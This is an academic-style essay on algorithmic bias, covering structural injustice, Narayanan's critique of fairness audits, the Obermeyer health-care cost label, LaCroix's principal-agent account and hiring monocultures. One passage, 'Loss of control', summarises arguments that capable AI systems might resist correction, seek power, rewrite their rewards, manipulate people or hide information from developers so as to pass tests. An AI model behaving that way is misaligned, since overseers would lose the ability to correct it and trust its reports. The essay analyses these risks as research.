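The points for names and sex at St George's had nothing to do with who would make a good doctor. The structural argument is about a harder case, in which the model's predictions are correct. Suppose a firm promotes 40 of every 100 white recruits but only 20 of every 100 equally able Black recruits, because its senior staff are mostly white and tend to mentor people they know socially. The firm then trains a model to predict promotion and hires everyone predicted to be promoted. From 100 white and 100 Black applicants, a perfect model would select 40 white and 20 Black applicants. It would make no mistakes about either group, so it would pass any fairness test that compares error rates. But the firm would have few Black recruits, and later few senior Black staff to mentor the next ones.

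Kassam and Marino use a similar example to argue that accuracy and equal error rates are the wrong things to check. They call the use of an algorithm racially discriminatory if it harms marginalised people in ways that add to racial stratification, the ranking of racial groups by wealth and power. The definition is deliberately one-sided, so a model that arbitrarily marked down white applicants would be biased in the ordinary sense but not racially discriminatory in theirs. Most measures of group fairness treat the groups as interchangeable. Hanna and colleagues (2020), whom *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) quotes in a discussion of AI in education, object that treating them this way denies the hierarchy between them.

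The harm can also build up over several decisions that each look reasonable. Black Americans tend to be poorer, and poorer people tend to have worse credit scores. An insurer that charges people with bad scores more may predict its costs correctly, but its premiums make those people poorer still. Prince and Schwarcz describe a longer chain in which a hiring model keeps someone out of steady work. That makes insurance and health care harder to get, which makes higher education harder to get too. Each organisation treats the previous one's decision as a fact about the applicant. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) compares such cases with the philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of structural injustice, and stresses that the chain can produce injustice although nobody in it is blameworthy or legally liable.

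Kassam and Marino suggest a collective, forward-looking responsibility, which concerns what organisations should do to improve matters and does not depend on finding a culprit. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* takes one option from the scholar Ben Green, which is to leave the predictions alone and change what the organisation does with them. The firm could use its model to find recruits who are unlikely to get a mentor, and give them one.

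The social-impact view can conflict with fairness between individuals. The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues that wrongful imprisonment does more damage to Black communities than to white ones, so courts should require a higher risk score before acting against a Black suspect. Hellman objects that benefits to some members of a group, including people the algorithm never scored, cannot make up for unfairness to other members. Kassam and Marino reply that fairness may not be the central value in opposing racism. Their position is consistent, but a white defendant still has a complaint if a court jails him at a score at which it would have released a Black defendant, and they do not explain why other considerations should outweigh that complaint.

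### Narayanan's case against "algorithmic fairness"

Arvind Narayanan, one of the three computer scientists behind the word-embedding test, later co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, an essay for a 2026 collection, Narayanan (2025) judges that, leaving generative AI aside, a decade of work on fair algorithms has done very little to prevent harm from automated decisions. Debate about software that predicts reoffending, for example, has centred on whether it makes more mistakes about Black defendants. He asks whether courts would be right to use the software even if it made no more mistakes about them than about others, since jailing people before trial for crimes they might commit is open to objection whatever their race.

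Bias audits, which check whether a system's results differ between groups, have become standard for hiring software. Vendors sell tools that score applicants on recorded video interviews, or on games in which they decide how long to wait before popping a virtual balloon. As far as Narayanan knows, no vendor has let independent researchers check whether these scores predict how well anyone does the job. When journalists tested a video tool called Retorio, the same recording scored much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. A tool that scored applicants at random could pass a bias audit, because every group would get about the same average score. Under Griggs, too, an employer has to show that a test relates to the job only if the test excludes one group more than another, so an employer using a tool with equal results would not have to show what Duke Power could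 not.

He thinks such a tool still does harm, because making applicants perform for a machine demeans them. Employers mostly use these tools to fill low-paid jobs in shops and call centres, so the harm falls on poorer people, and a fairness measure applied to one system at a time cannot detect this. He calls the push for fairness here "a bandage for a bandage", since the software already covers up a hiring process that doesn't work. He admits it is hard to test whether audits delay deeper reform or simply fail to bring it about.

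Narayanan traces the persistence of harm to three root causes. The first is that a disparity is often a symptom of a failing institution, and repairing it takes reformers who specialise in that institution. The second is that people have no way to get an explanation or to appeal, as in the Dutch welfare-fraud scandal that brought down the government in 2021. The third is political disagreement. For example, in 2016 Amazon offered free same-day delivery in neighbourhoods it said it had chosen for cost and efficiency. White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in those neighbourhoods. Narayanan thinks this unjust, but asks how much of the country's past injustice a company should have to remedy, and who gets to decide. Researchers can write a definition of fairness to fit almost any answer. He concludes that the question belongs to democratic politics, where redistribution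 is unpopular, at least in the United States.

The category error named in his title is treating fairness as a property of an algorithm. An algorithm has statistical properties, but whether people are treated fairly depends on an organisation's whole decision-making process. His best evidence is Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky, where judges began to use risk scores in setting bail. White defendants benefited more than Black defendants overall, but within any one county releases rose by similar amounts for both groups. The gap arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did, which an audit of the scores alone would not have shown.

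He therefore proposes to study "algorithmic bureaucracies", organisations, public or private, in which people and software together set goals, turn them into policies and decide individual cases. Setting goals is harder than engineers tend to assume. Machine learning needs an explicit objective from the start, but Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that officials discover how much they value things like speed and accuracy relative to each other only when they choose between actual policies. If officials cannot state an objective, the engineers may pick one that is technically convenient. Narayanan says that algorithms for allocating transplant organs have prioritised utilitarian aims, such as saving the most lives, with little public debate.

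On policies, he wants researchers to count costs they usually take as fixed. A welfare agency might do more good by helping more people than by paying for a model that identifies the neediest slightly better, and Juan Carlos Perdomo has worked out when it would. On individual cases, he wants to know how staff use a model's advice. In one study, 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they had information it lacked.

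### Whether the model's design still matters

An engineer could object that this view makes the model look unimportant, when its design sometimes decides the outcome. In Britain in 2020, a grading formula less tied to each school's record would have let strong pupils at weak schools get top grades, even with the same schools, pupils and officials. Narayanan himself lists cases in which an organisation changed or scrapped a discriminatory algorithm. Facebook changed how it targets advertisements, British police altered a tool that flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods, and Amazon scrapped a résumé screener that was biased against women.

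He replies that such cases are few and that none of these organisations would have acted without public scrutiny or legal pressure. He supports this with examples rather than a count, so it is hard to say how few there are. He does not want to give up technical work either. He complains that structural critics have engaged too little with how the systems operate, which leaves them with blunt questions such as whether to build a system at all. He hopes for a "third wave" of research that combines their concern for institutions with measurement and technical detail.

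The objection and the reply both apply to St George's. Removing the points for names and sex from the program would have ended the open discrimination at once, although other details on the form might still have acted as proxies. Evans, the administrator who ran the program, raised the problem in 1984. According to Collier, his manager told him to keep it confidential, and the school kept using the program for two more years.

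## The view that bias is a value-alignment problem

An AI system can also treat a group badly because the objective its developers gave it differs from what they or other people wanted. On this view, a hiring model that rejects good female applicants has the same kind of fault as the boat that circled for points.

### Instructions that leave things out

The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield made an early case for this view in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They trace the alignment problem to differences between the reward function that developers specify and what the relevant humans value, including the designer, the user and anyone else the system affects. They call fairness and bias "fundamentally alignment problems", and mention the goal of choosing between job applicants by ability and not by gender or race. They also list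 the problem of building a system that lets people switch it off.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield base their argument on an analogy with contracts. Suppose a buyer promises $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. This seemingly complete contract doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. To cover everything, the parties would have to imagine every possible event, agree on the right response, and describe it clearly enough for a court to enforce. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that this is usually impossible. Similarly, a developer may not think of every situation, may find it too expensive to provide for those she does think of, or may not know how to express what she wants in a form that a system can learn. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

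Contracts between people work even though they are incomplete, because law and custom supply the missing terms. An employer who asks a recruiter for people like the firm's best staff does not need to add that being male should not count, because fairness is an unstated term of the request. The recruiter may still discriminate, but she knows that she is not supposed to. A model trained on the same staff's records lacks this background knowledge, and will use sex or a proxy for it if that improves its predictions.

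Others soon grouped bias with alignment too. Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020), a book for general readers, discusses stereotyped word embeddings and risk scores for defendants alongside a boat-racing AI that circled for points instead of finishing the race. Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020), in *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems*, treat fairness as one of several values that a system should respect while it does its job. They think this makes conflicts between values easier to see. For example, developers who want a model to work better for a minority may need more data about its members, and collecting it puts those people's privacy at greater risk.

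Osoba and his co-authors, who worked at the RAND Corporation, also argue that aligning each model is not enough, and that the whole arrangement of people and software needs to be aligned. In one child-welfare system, caseworkers received a more accurate tool for flagging high-risk cases but overrode it more often than was justified. This position is close to Narayanan's idea of "algorithmic bureaucracies", although Osoba and his co-authors start from alignment and Narayanan starts from institutions.

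Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, call biased systems cases of "social value misalignment", because they fall short of fairness or of what a society wants from them. They see this as partly an old problem, since earlier technologies also had values built in. Their example is the low bridges that Robert Moses designed in New York, which limited public transport from poorer, mostly non-white neighbourhoods. But they also think that AI brings new difficulties. Trained models are often opaque, and a system that learns can produce solutions or failures that surprise its designers. People can also demand more of AI, because it makes sense to ask whether a system is disposed to act compassionately across many situations, whereas with a bridge they can ask only whether its designer was compassionate.

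### A model that predicted cost instead of need

American health systems run programmes that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to decide who should get them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used tool in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (*Science*, 2019). They had access to its inputs, predictions and objective, along with records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

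The tool predicted a patient's total medical costs for the following year from one year of insurance claims, which included diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who could consider enrolling them.

The tool was close to unbiased as a predictor of costs. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. Yet at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

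Both findings hold because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The difference was $1,801 per year with the number of chronic illnesses held constant. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover was not the reason. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons, including difficulty with transport or time off work, distrust of the health-care system, and the way doctors perceive Black patients. Because of the spending gap, an algorithm that predicted cost accurately had to underestimate how ill Black patients were compared with white patients.

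The arithmetic is easy to see in a made-up case. Let $n$ be a patient's units of medical need and $k_g$ the yearly cost of one unit in group $g$. In group A a unit costs $1,000, and in group B it costs $700, because people in group B get less care for the same illness. A programme enrols everyone with a predicted cost of at least $7,000, so a patient gets in when

$$k_g\, n \ge 7000, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad n \ge \frac{7000}{k_g}.$$

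Patients in group A get a place at 7 units of need, but patients in group B must reach 10. Someone in B with 9 units costs $6,300 and is left out, while someone in A with 7 units gets a place. The model has predicted both costs perfectly, so more data or a better learning algorithm would not help. Hiding which group a patient belongs to would not help much either, because past bills already reflect the difference between the groups.

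Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients on either side were equally ill. The Black share of patients whom the hospital would identify automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which a working model would have to predict, so the researchers also trained three new models on the same records, again without race, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

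| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could have defended any of these labels. The programme was partly meant to cut costs, and the Society of Actuaries had used cost prediction to compare the ten most widely used tools. But the choice of label could nearly double the share of Black patients in the top group.

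The doctors who made the final decisions corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with the same scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score.

The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new label that combined health with cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was a first experiment, and they planned to include similar improvements in a later version of the product.

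The result is good evidence for the alignment view, because changing the objective removed most of the measured bias without changing anyone's attitudes. The objective explains how unequal care got into the scores. But changing it did not change the health-care system, so Black patients would still get less care for the same illness outside the programme, and the institutional view better explains why.

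### LaCroix's structural account

LaCroix (2026) gives the most developed version of the view in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. It builds on the principal-agent problem from economics. A principal, such as the owner of a factory, delegates work to an agent, such as a manager, who may not do what the owner would want. The manager may have different aims, or may know things the owner does not.

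Economists distinguish several gaps in information. The owner may be unable to see what the manager does (moral hazard) or to judge the manager's abilities before hiring (adverse selection). She may also see that something went wrong but be unable to prove it to a court (non-verifiability). In the idealised theory, an owner who could see everything could write a contract that made serving her in the manager's interest, so different aims alone need not cause trouble. A manager who shares all her aims may still act against her wishes if one of them lacks information.

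LaCroix defines the value-alignment problem for AI in these terms. It is a problem that arises when human principals delegate tasks to an AI agent, and it can arise whenever either of two conditions holds:

- the agent's objective function is misaligned with the true objective of its principals, or
- there are gaps in information between the principals and the agent.

A human manager has his own aims, but LaCroix holds that an AI system has no inherent values, only the objective that people program into it. Conflict arises with AI because people cannot state their goals completely and correctly.

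Misalignment can vary along three axes. The objectives axis concerns how well the formal objective captures the real goal. LaCroix's main example is predictive policing, which is supposed to reduce crime by sending police where they are most needed. Nobody can observe future crime, so the models learn from past arrests, which measure police activity better than they measure crime. Police go where they made arrests before and make more arrests there, so the next model rates the same neighbourhoods as even riskier.

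The information axis concerns how well people can observe, understand and check the system. A system could fail on this axis even if its objective were perfect. LaCroix matches each of the economists' gaps to a difficulty with AI. Adverse selection resembles adopting a neural network that nobody can interpret. Moral hazard resembles a learning process that nobody can fully observe, and non-verifiability resembles the difficulty of supervising systems as they become larger and more widespread.

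The principals axis concerns whose goals count. LaCroix uses "shareholders" broadly for those who build, deploy, regulate or use a system, and "stakeholders" for those it affects. The groups overlap, but the worst cases tend to arise where they don't overlap. People in a heavily policed neighbourhood are stakeholders in the policing model, yet they have the least power to correct it. A system may therefore be aligned with one principal's goals and misaligned with another's.

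Progress on one axis does not guarantee progress on the others and can set them back. A better objective may need a more complex model that fewer people understand, and including more people's goals makes the objective harder to state. The health-care tool had a problem on every axis. Cost was a poor measure of need. Outsiders could rarely examine such proprietary tools, and the usual accuracy check compared predictions with costs, so it could not reveal the bias. The principals also had different goals, since an insurer may want to spend less while a patient wants treatment.

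LaCroix also proposes a scaling hypothesis, that alignment becomes harder as models become more general, as organisations use them in more settings, and as the people they affect become more diverse. General models have to behave well in situations unlike their training, each new setting has its own rules and risks, and a larger public disagrees about more. LaCroix contrasts this with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its goal is narrow and easy to formalise, and few people have a direct stake in its results.

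LaCroix offers the hypothesis as a structural claim, not a theorem. It will be hard to test because the three kinds of growth tend to happen together. The health-care tool only partly fits the hypothesis, because it did a single narrow task and still went badly wrong. The number and variety of patients probably mattered more than its generality.

On this account, AI alignment is a special case of coordination among agents with different goals and information, so bias in AI belongs to the same family of problems as disputes between shareholders and managers, or voters and politicians. It also implies that alignment is a matter of governance that nobody can solve once and for all. The useful questions are whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. Regulators can restrict which objectives a system may pursue, audits and incident reports can narrow the gaps in information,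 and public consultation can add principals. LaCroix considers a rival proposal, that a system counts as aligned if people choose its objectives by a fair procedure. LaCroix replies that people can follow a fair procedure and still pick a bad proxy, and may lack the information to notice.

LaCroix goes too far in arguing that, for complex goals, measuring the degree of misalignment is impossible in principle, since anyone who could measure the gap between proxy and goal could use the measurement to build a better proxy. Obermeyer and colleagues did roughly that when they compared cost with a second measure, the number of chronic conditions, found a gap, and used the result to improve the objective. The second measure is also a proxy, and it may understate the gap because people who get less care may have illnesses that no doctor has recorded. But one can discover that a proxy is bad without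 having a perfect one. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), from Chicago Booth's Center for Applied AI, turns this approach into advice for organisations, starting with asking what information an ideal algorithm would provide.

### Helpful systems and prejudiced principals

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses a much narrower definition. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He compares such an AI to a human assistant who is trying her hardest to help, and who can be aligned even if she misjudges what her employer wants or what is right. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he called this property "intent alignment" and described the stereotypical failure as a system that wants the world to contain a lot of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

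Suppose a hospital asks a chatbot to rank patients by need. The chatbot understands the request and tries to carry it out, but it treats low past spending as a sign of good health and so ranks Black patients too low. The chatbot is biased even though it is aligned by Christiano's definition. The original tool is harder to classify, because a formula that turns insurance claims into predicted costs isn't trying to do anything. Many systems in the literature on bias are like this.

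Christiano's definition does not refute the broader ones. He presents it as narrower than some others, and in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* he said that his conception leaves out most of what people normally worry about. But he draws the line there for a practical reason. He thinks honest errors probably call for quite different techniques than a system that is not trying to help. The health-care tool supports him to some extent. Correcting it took people who understood medical records and could think of a better label, and that skill would be of limited use against a system that had stopped pursuing the goal people gave it.

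A system can also be biased because it does exactly what its user wants. A landlord might train a model to copy his choice of tenants, including his refusal to rent to members of an ethnic minority. If the model copies him perfectly, it does what he intends. The program at St George's came close to this. As Gabriel and Ghazavi point out, people's instructions, intentions and preferences can all be unethical. If alignment means doing what the user wants, then the systems in some of the clearest cases of bias are aligned.

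The usual reply is to count more people as principals. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield include everyone the system affects, and LaCroix devotes an axis to this. Gabriel and Ghazavi want systems to follow principles that the people affected would widely endorse. On any of these accounts, the landlord's model is misaligned because it fails the applicants it rejects.

This reply allows the landlord's model to count as misaligned, but it doesn't identify what makes the model biased. If a hospital adopts the corrected health-care tool without adding places, some healthier white patients lose places to sicker Black patients. The new model is less aligned with those white patients' interests than the old one was, yet few people would call it biased against them. Their complaint is weaker because the places were meant for the people who needed them most. This judgment relies on a principle of fairness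 that isn't part of the definition of misalignment.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield partly concede the point. They note that any coherent measure of a society's welfare requires a collective judgement about which values to pursue, so some people's values will always lose out. LaCroix likewise denies that a sufficiently complex system could be fully aligned for everyone. The framework can help identify who gains and who loses from a system, but deciding which losses are unjust takes a separate moral argument. People who agree that fairness matters may still disagree about which measure of it to use.

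### Whether so wide a class explains anything

If every complex system is misaligned with somebody, we learn little when we are told that a biased one is. LaCroix's condition about information widens the class of misaligned systems further. Most people who use a pocket calculator don't know how its circuits work, so there is an information gap between them and it. LaCroix could answer that a gap only makes an alignment problem possible, and that the calculator gives its users what they want. But then the definition describes where problems may occur, and we need another test to tell whether a problem has occurred.

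Classifying bias as a value-alignment problem also doesn't explain who gets hurt. The boat and the health-care tool both followed a bad proxy, but only the tool's mistake harmed a social group. To explain why it harmed Black patients, we have to know how American health care treats them.

Even so, the comparison is useful if it helps people see what to check. Obermeyer and colleagues list other labels that may have the same fault. Ratings that judge hospitals by deaths or readmissions penalise those that serve poor or non-white patients. Hiring models that predict supervisors' ratings learn the supervisors' prejudices. A developer who tests only how well a model predicts its label will miss these faults. The same warning applies where no prejudice or past mistreatment is involved, as when k-means left the small group without a centre.

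All of this support concerns the objectives axis. The claim that a biased system is often optimizing a bad proxy can be checked case by case, and it suggests a remedy. The claim that bias is misalignment in LaCroix's widest sense covers more cases but gives less guidance about each.

### Loss of control

Many people who work on alignment worry most about systems that would resist correction. Gabriel and Ghazavi summarise an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell that almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that stays switched on and has plenty of money and computing power. A sufficiently capable system might therefore seek these things whatever its goal, even at people's expense. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the term "strongly strategic" for systems that could rewrite their own reward functions, alter their hardware or manipulate people.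 Such a system might withhold information from its developers to stop them from changing its reward.

The health-care tool could not act strategically. Once the researchers and the manufacturer knew about the bias, they removed most of it by changing the label the tool was trained to predict. Until then, the obstacles had been human ones, namely trade secrecy and the industry's usual tests. Tests are less trustworthy with a strategic system, because the system may have a reason to pass them. Similarly, honest mistakes and fraud can both make a company's accounts wrong, but an auditor who suspects fraud has to consider that someone may be hiding the evidence.

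Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see more continuity than this. They argue that a conflict of interest exists whenever a system's reward differs from what people value, because each side can then do well by its own standard at the other's expense. They call such systems "weakly strategic" and think these systems are already common. A strongly strategic system would have the same kind of flaw in its reward but more ability to protect it.

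This is plausible for the boat, which chose its own moves, but the health-care tool only produced a number for each patient. It could not have kept patients away from doctors to make its low predictions come true. A predictor with a bad label therefore differs from an agent with a bad reward, even if the agent cannot deceive.

LaCroix's position that AI systems have no values of their own is about where a system's goal comes from. Even if that is true, a goal that people programmed could give a capable system a reason to prevent them from changing it.

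A better defence is to accept the difference between bias and loss of control. Both can be forms of misalignment without being equally dangerous or having the same remedy. Gabriel and Ghazavi discuss both in one chapter but describe separate problems and methods. Experiments are needed to find out whether the two share causes inside actual models. The 84% reduction shows that developers can correct a bad objective in a system that does not resist, but it is not evidence that they could do so in a system that does.

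## The view that machine learning makes bias a new kind of problem

*Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, brought to a wide public the worry that one hiring model can shut a person out of many firms. O'Neil writes that scale turns such systems "from local nuisances into tsunami forces". One of her cases, retold in Hedden and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), is Kyle Behm, whose job applications failed repeatedly. He eventually learned that all the firms were using the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected a mental health condition and lowered his score for it.

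People who hold this view can agree that a model's bias began with prejudice, an institution's routines or a bad objective. They think that automation then changes the problem. Some stress opacity, but their more distinctive arguments concern the protections people lose when software decides, the effect of many organisations relying on one model, and predictions that shape the data for the next model. (LaCroix's scaling hypothesis is a different claim, about how hard widely used models are to align.)

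### What automation removes

In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their fairness textbook, Narayanan, Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt reject the common defence that people are black boxes too, and often more biased than a model. Bureaucracies, rather than lone individuals, usually decide who gets a loan, a job or a university place. They use formal rules and several people with set roles, partly because individuals are inconsistent. They often also give reasons and let people correct mistakes or appeal. The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, whom the chapter quotes, argues that we require officials to give reasons because we cannot see into their heads. Human opacity is therefore a poor excuse for a model that gives no reasons.

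What people lose when a decision is automated depends on what the software does. In the simplest form of automation, programmers turn existing rules into code. They may misread a rule or fill a gap in it with their own policy, and the finished program can't take account of facts that nobody foresaw. One American system for deciding who should get a state-funded carer included a question about foot problems. An assessor answered no for one person because they were an amputee. A caseworker could have seen that the answer defeated the purpose of the question. A loan applicant can tell a loan officer about an error in her credit file, but an online form may give her nowhere to report it.

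Some systems use machine learning to imitate judgements that people used to make informally, such as teachers' grades for essays. A model may match most of the grades by rewarding sophisticated vocabulary, which good essays tend to have, without checking whether the argument makes sense. It can copy the teachers' prejudices and still fail to measure the qualities they were grading. People may also scrutinise it less than they did the teachers, because its grades look objective.

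The chapter calls the remaining form "predictive optimization". The organisation chooses an outcome to predict, and the data determine which facts about a person count and how much. An admissions committee that might once have argued about how to weigh marks, leadership and financial need now argues mostly about the target, such as university grades, and finds it hard to fit its other aims into one number. One advantage is that the organisation has to state what it is trying to achieve. By contrast, Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang found that American housing authorities rarely made explicit their reasons for ranking veterans above households with especially heavy rents.

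The limits of prediction also make appeals more important. The chapter puts the accuracy of a typical deployed model at 0.7 to 0.8 AUC, a scale on which 0.5 is guessing. If a model this accurate predicts child abuse and compares a family where abuse will occur with one where it will not, it will rank the wrong family as higher risk 20 to 30% of the time. Parents who lose custody of a child because of such a score have a strong interest in knowing the reasons and being able to respond to them.

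Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call machine learning "uniquely dangerous" for high-stakes decisions, but some of their evidence concerns automation in general. They say themselves that the problems with coding existing rules do not come from machine learning. A welfare office that puts its old rules into software and dismisses its caseworkers takes away people's chance to object, while an office that uses a learned model can keep an appeals desk. Predictive optimization is the newest element because it changes who or what chooses the decision criteria.

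### When an arbitrary rule becomes a wrong

Some of the patterns a model learns are coincidences in its training data. If the data include a few Williams College graduates who all happened to be bad employees, the model may reject every later applicant from Williams, although the college has nothing to do with the job. In 2022 the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman used this example to ask whether such a rule wrongs the people it rejects.

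Creel and Hellman argue that an arbitrary hiring algorithm does not wrong applicants if only one employer uses it. Calling its rule arbitrary must mean that the rule serves the employer's own aims badly, since a program applies the rule consistently and so it is neither unpredictable nor unconstrained. But an employer has no duty to applicants to pursue profit efficiently. A manager who hires only people who enjoy puns will miss good candidates, but they think she is merely foolish. If she rejects people for their race, she does wrong them, but for a reason other than arbitrariness. She may also wrong applicants if she has announced other criteria and they have relied on her word.

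But if most employers use the model, Williams graduates lose access to much of the labour market. Creel and Hellman hold that excluding someone from so many important opportunities is a harm that needs justification, and that an arbitrary rule cannot justify it. Even a rule that predicts well may not justify it if the rule's only merit is that it helps employers. They therefore want employers' decisions to be less uniform. Developers can often build several models that are about equally accurate but make mistakes about different people. If an employer picked one at random for each decision, the mistakes would be spread over more applicants.

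*When is automated decision making legitimate?* is stricter about single decisions. It holds that an employer who chose applicants by the colour of their sneakers would disrespect them, even if they could easily apply elsewhere. This seems right for decisions that matter a lot to people, but someone who accepts it can still think the wrong is much greater when every employer uses the same rule.

Creel and Hellman's complaint covers more than social bias. A model might shut out graduates of one college, who are not an oppressed group, or a single person with an unusual combination of traits. It could make as many mistakes about men as about women and still wrongly reject the same individuals at every firm. Such a model is biased in the general sense, because it departs systematically from a norm, but the usual tests of fairness between groups would not reveal this bias.

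### The arithmetic of a shared model

Computer scientists call reliance on one model, or on models that make the same errors, a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop that one disease can destroy. Suppose ten employers each have a 0.2 chance of wrongly rejecting a good candidate. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is

$$0.2^{10} \approx 0.0000001,$$

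or about one in ten million. If all ten use one model, they make the same mistake together, and the chance is 0.2. In both cases she can expect $10 \times 0.2 = 2$ wrong rejections. An auditor who checked each employer separately would find the same error rate, although with the shared model one good candidate in five gets nowhere. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls this effect "outcome homogenization".

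The result depends heavily on how many employers share a model. If five employers share one and the other five decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her is $0.2 \times 0.2^5$, or about one in 16,000.

A shared model can also lead to worse hiring, even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for two firms that each hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms then choose in random order, each taking its highest-ranked remaining candidate. Under certain conditions, each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two hires would be better on average if both firms used their recruiters.

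In a made-up example of how this can happen, there are three applicants, two equally good and one weak. A recruiter ranks the weak applicant first 10% of the time, second 30% and last 60%. The algorithm is more accurate, ranking the weak applicant first 5% of the time, second 28% and last 67%. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the weak applicant, averaged over choosing first and choosing second.

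| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses its recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 16.50% | 11.05% |
| Firm uses its recruiter | 16.88% | 16.25% |

In each column the algorithm gives the firm a lower risk, so both firms adopt it. Each then has a risk of 16.50%, compared with 16.25% if both had kept their recruiters. The firm that chooses second is worse off because, with a shared list, it must take the second-ranked applicant, even if the list was wrong to rank the weak applicant that high. A separate list would give it an independent ranking.

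One of Kleinberg and Raghavan's conditions captures the value of that fresh opinion. Let $\pi$ and $\sigma$ be two independent lists of equal accuracy, and let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the values of the candidates whom $\pi$ ranks first and second. The condition is

$$\mathbb{E}[\pi_1-\pi_2 \mid \pi_1\neq\sigma_1]>0.$$

One condition is that each list's first choice is better on average than its second, even when the two lists rank different people first. The other is that a firm choosing second does better if its rival's list was less accurate, because the rival is then less likely to have taken the best person.

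The loss in the example is small, and later work suggests that this is typical. Hedden and Raghavan report a result from 2025 that when firms are free to choose their methods, the total value of their hires is at least half of the maximum possible, and usually much closer to the maximum. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no serious risk to overall welfare in the kind of market it models. These results concern the total quality of the people hired, not whether the same people are rejected again and again.

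### Whether real models fail the same people

The best evidence from systems in use comes from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games measuring traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Each model learned to distinguish at least 50 current employees in a job from random people in pymetrics' database. On average, the models recommended rejecting 41.8% of applicants for a position, and employers with thousands of applications were unlikely to reconsider them.

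Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Among those who applied to ten, 4% received none, which is also more than independent decisions would produce. Few of these people were assessed by exactly the same model twice. But pymetrics reused a person's game results for up to 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone in later applications.

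When the researchers had 495 models score 939 randomly chosen applicants, every applicant got recommendations from at least 52 models. But people do not apply for every job, so the researchers also simulated applications to jobs that similar applicants had sought. An applicant had to apply to 25 of these jobs to bring the risk of rejection from all of them below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten applications would have been enough.

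The same data show how scale can hide social bias. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio that passes the four-fifths test. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, about 11% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of the applications from Black applicants. The company had tried to remove bias from every model, and the games contained no obvious information about race.

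The study's main weakness is that it has no independent measure of ability. Some people rejected by ten models may have been unsuitable for all ten jobs, in which case the models were right to reject them. The figures show that rejections cluster, but not how many were mistakes.

Different companies' language models may also behave like one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected from random guessing. Part of this may be because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But the more accurate two models were, the more their errors agreed, even if different companies had made them.

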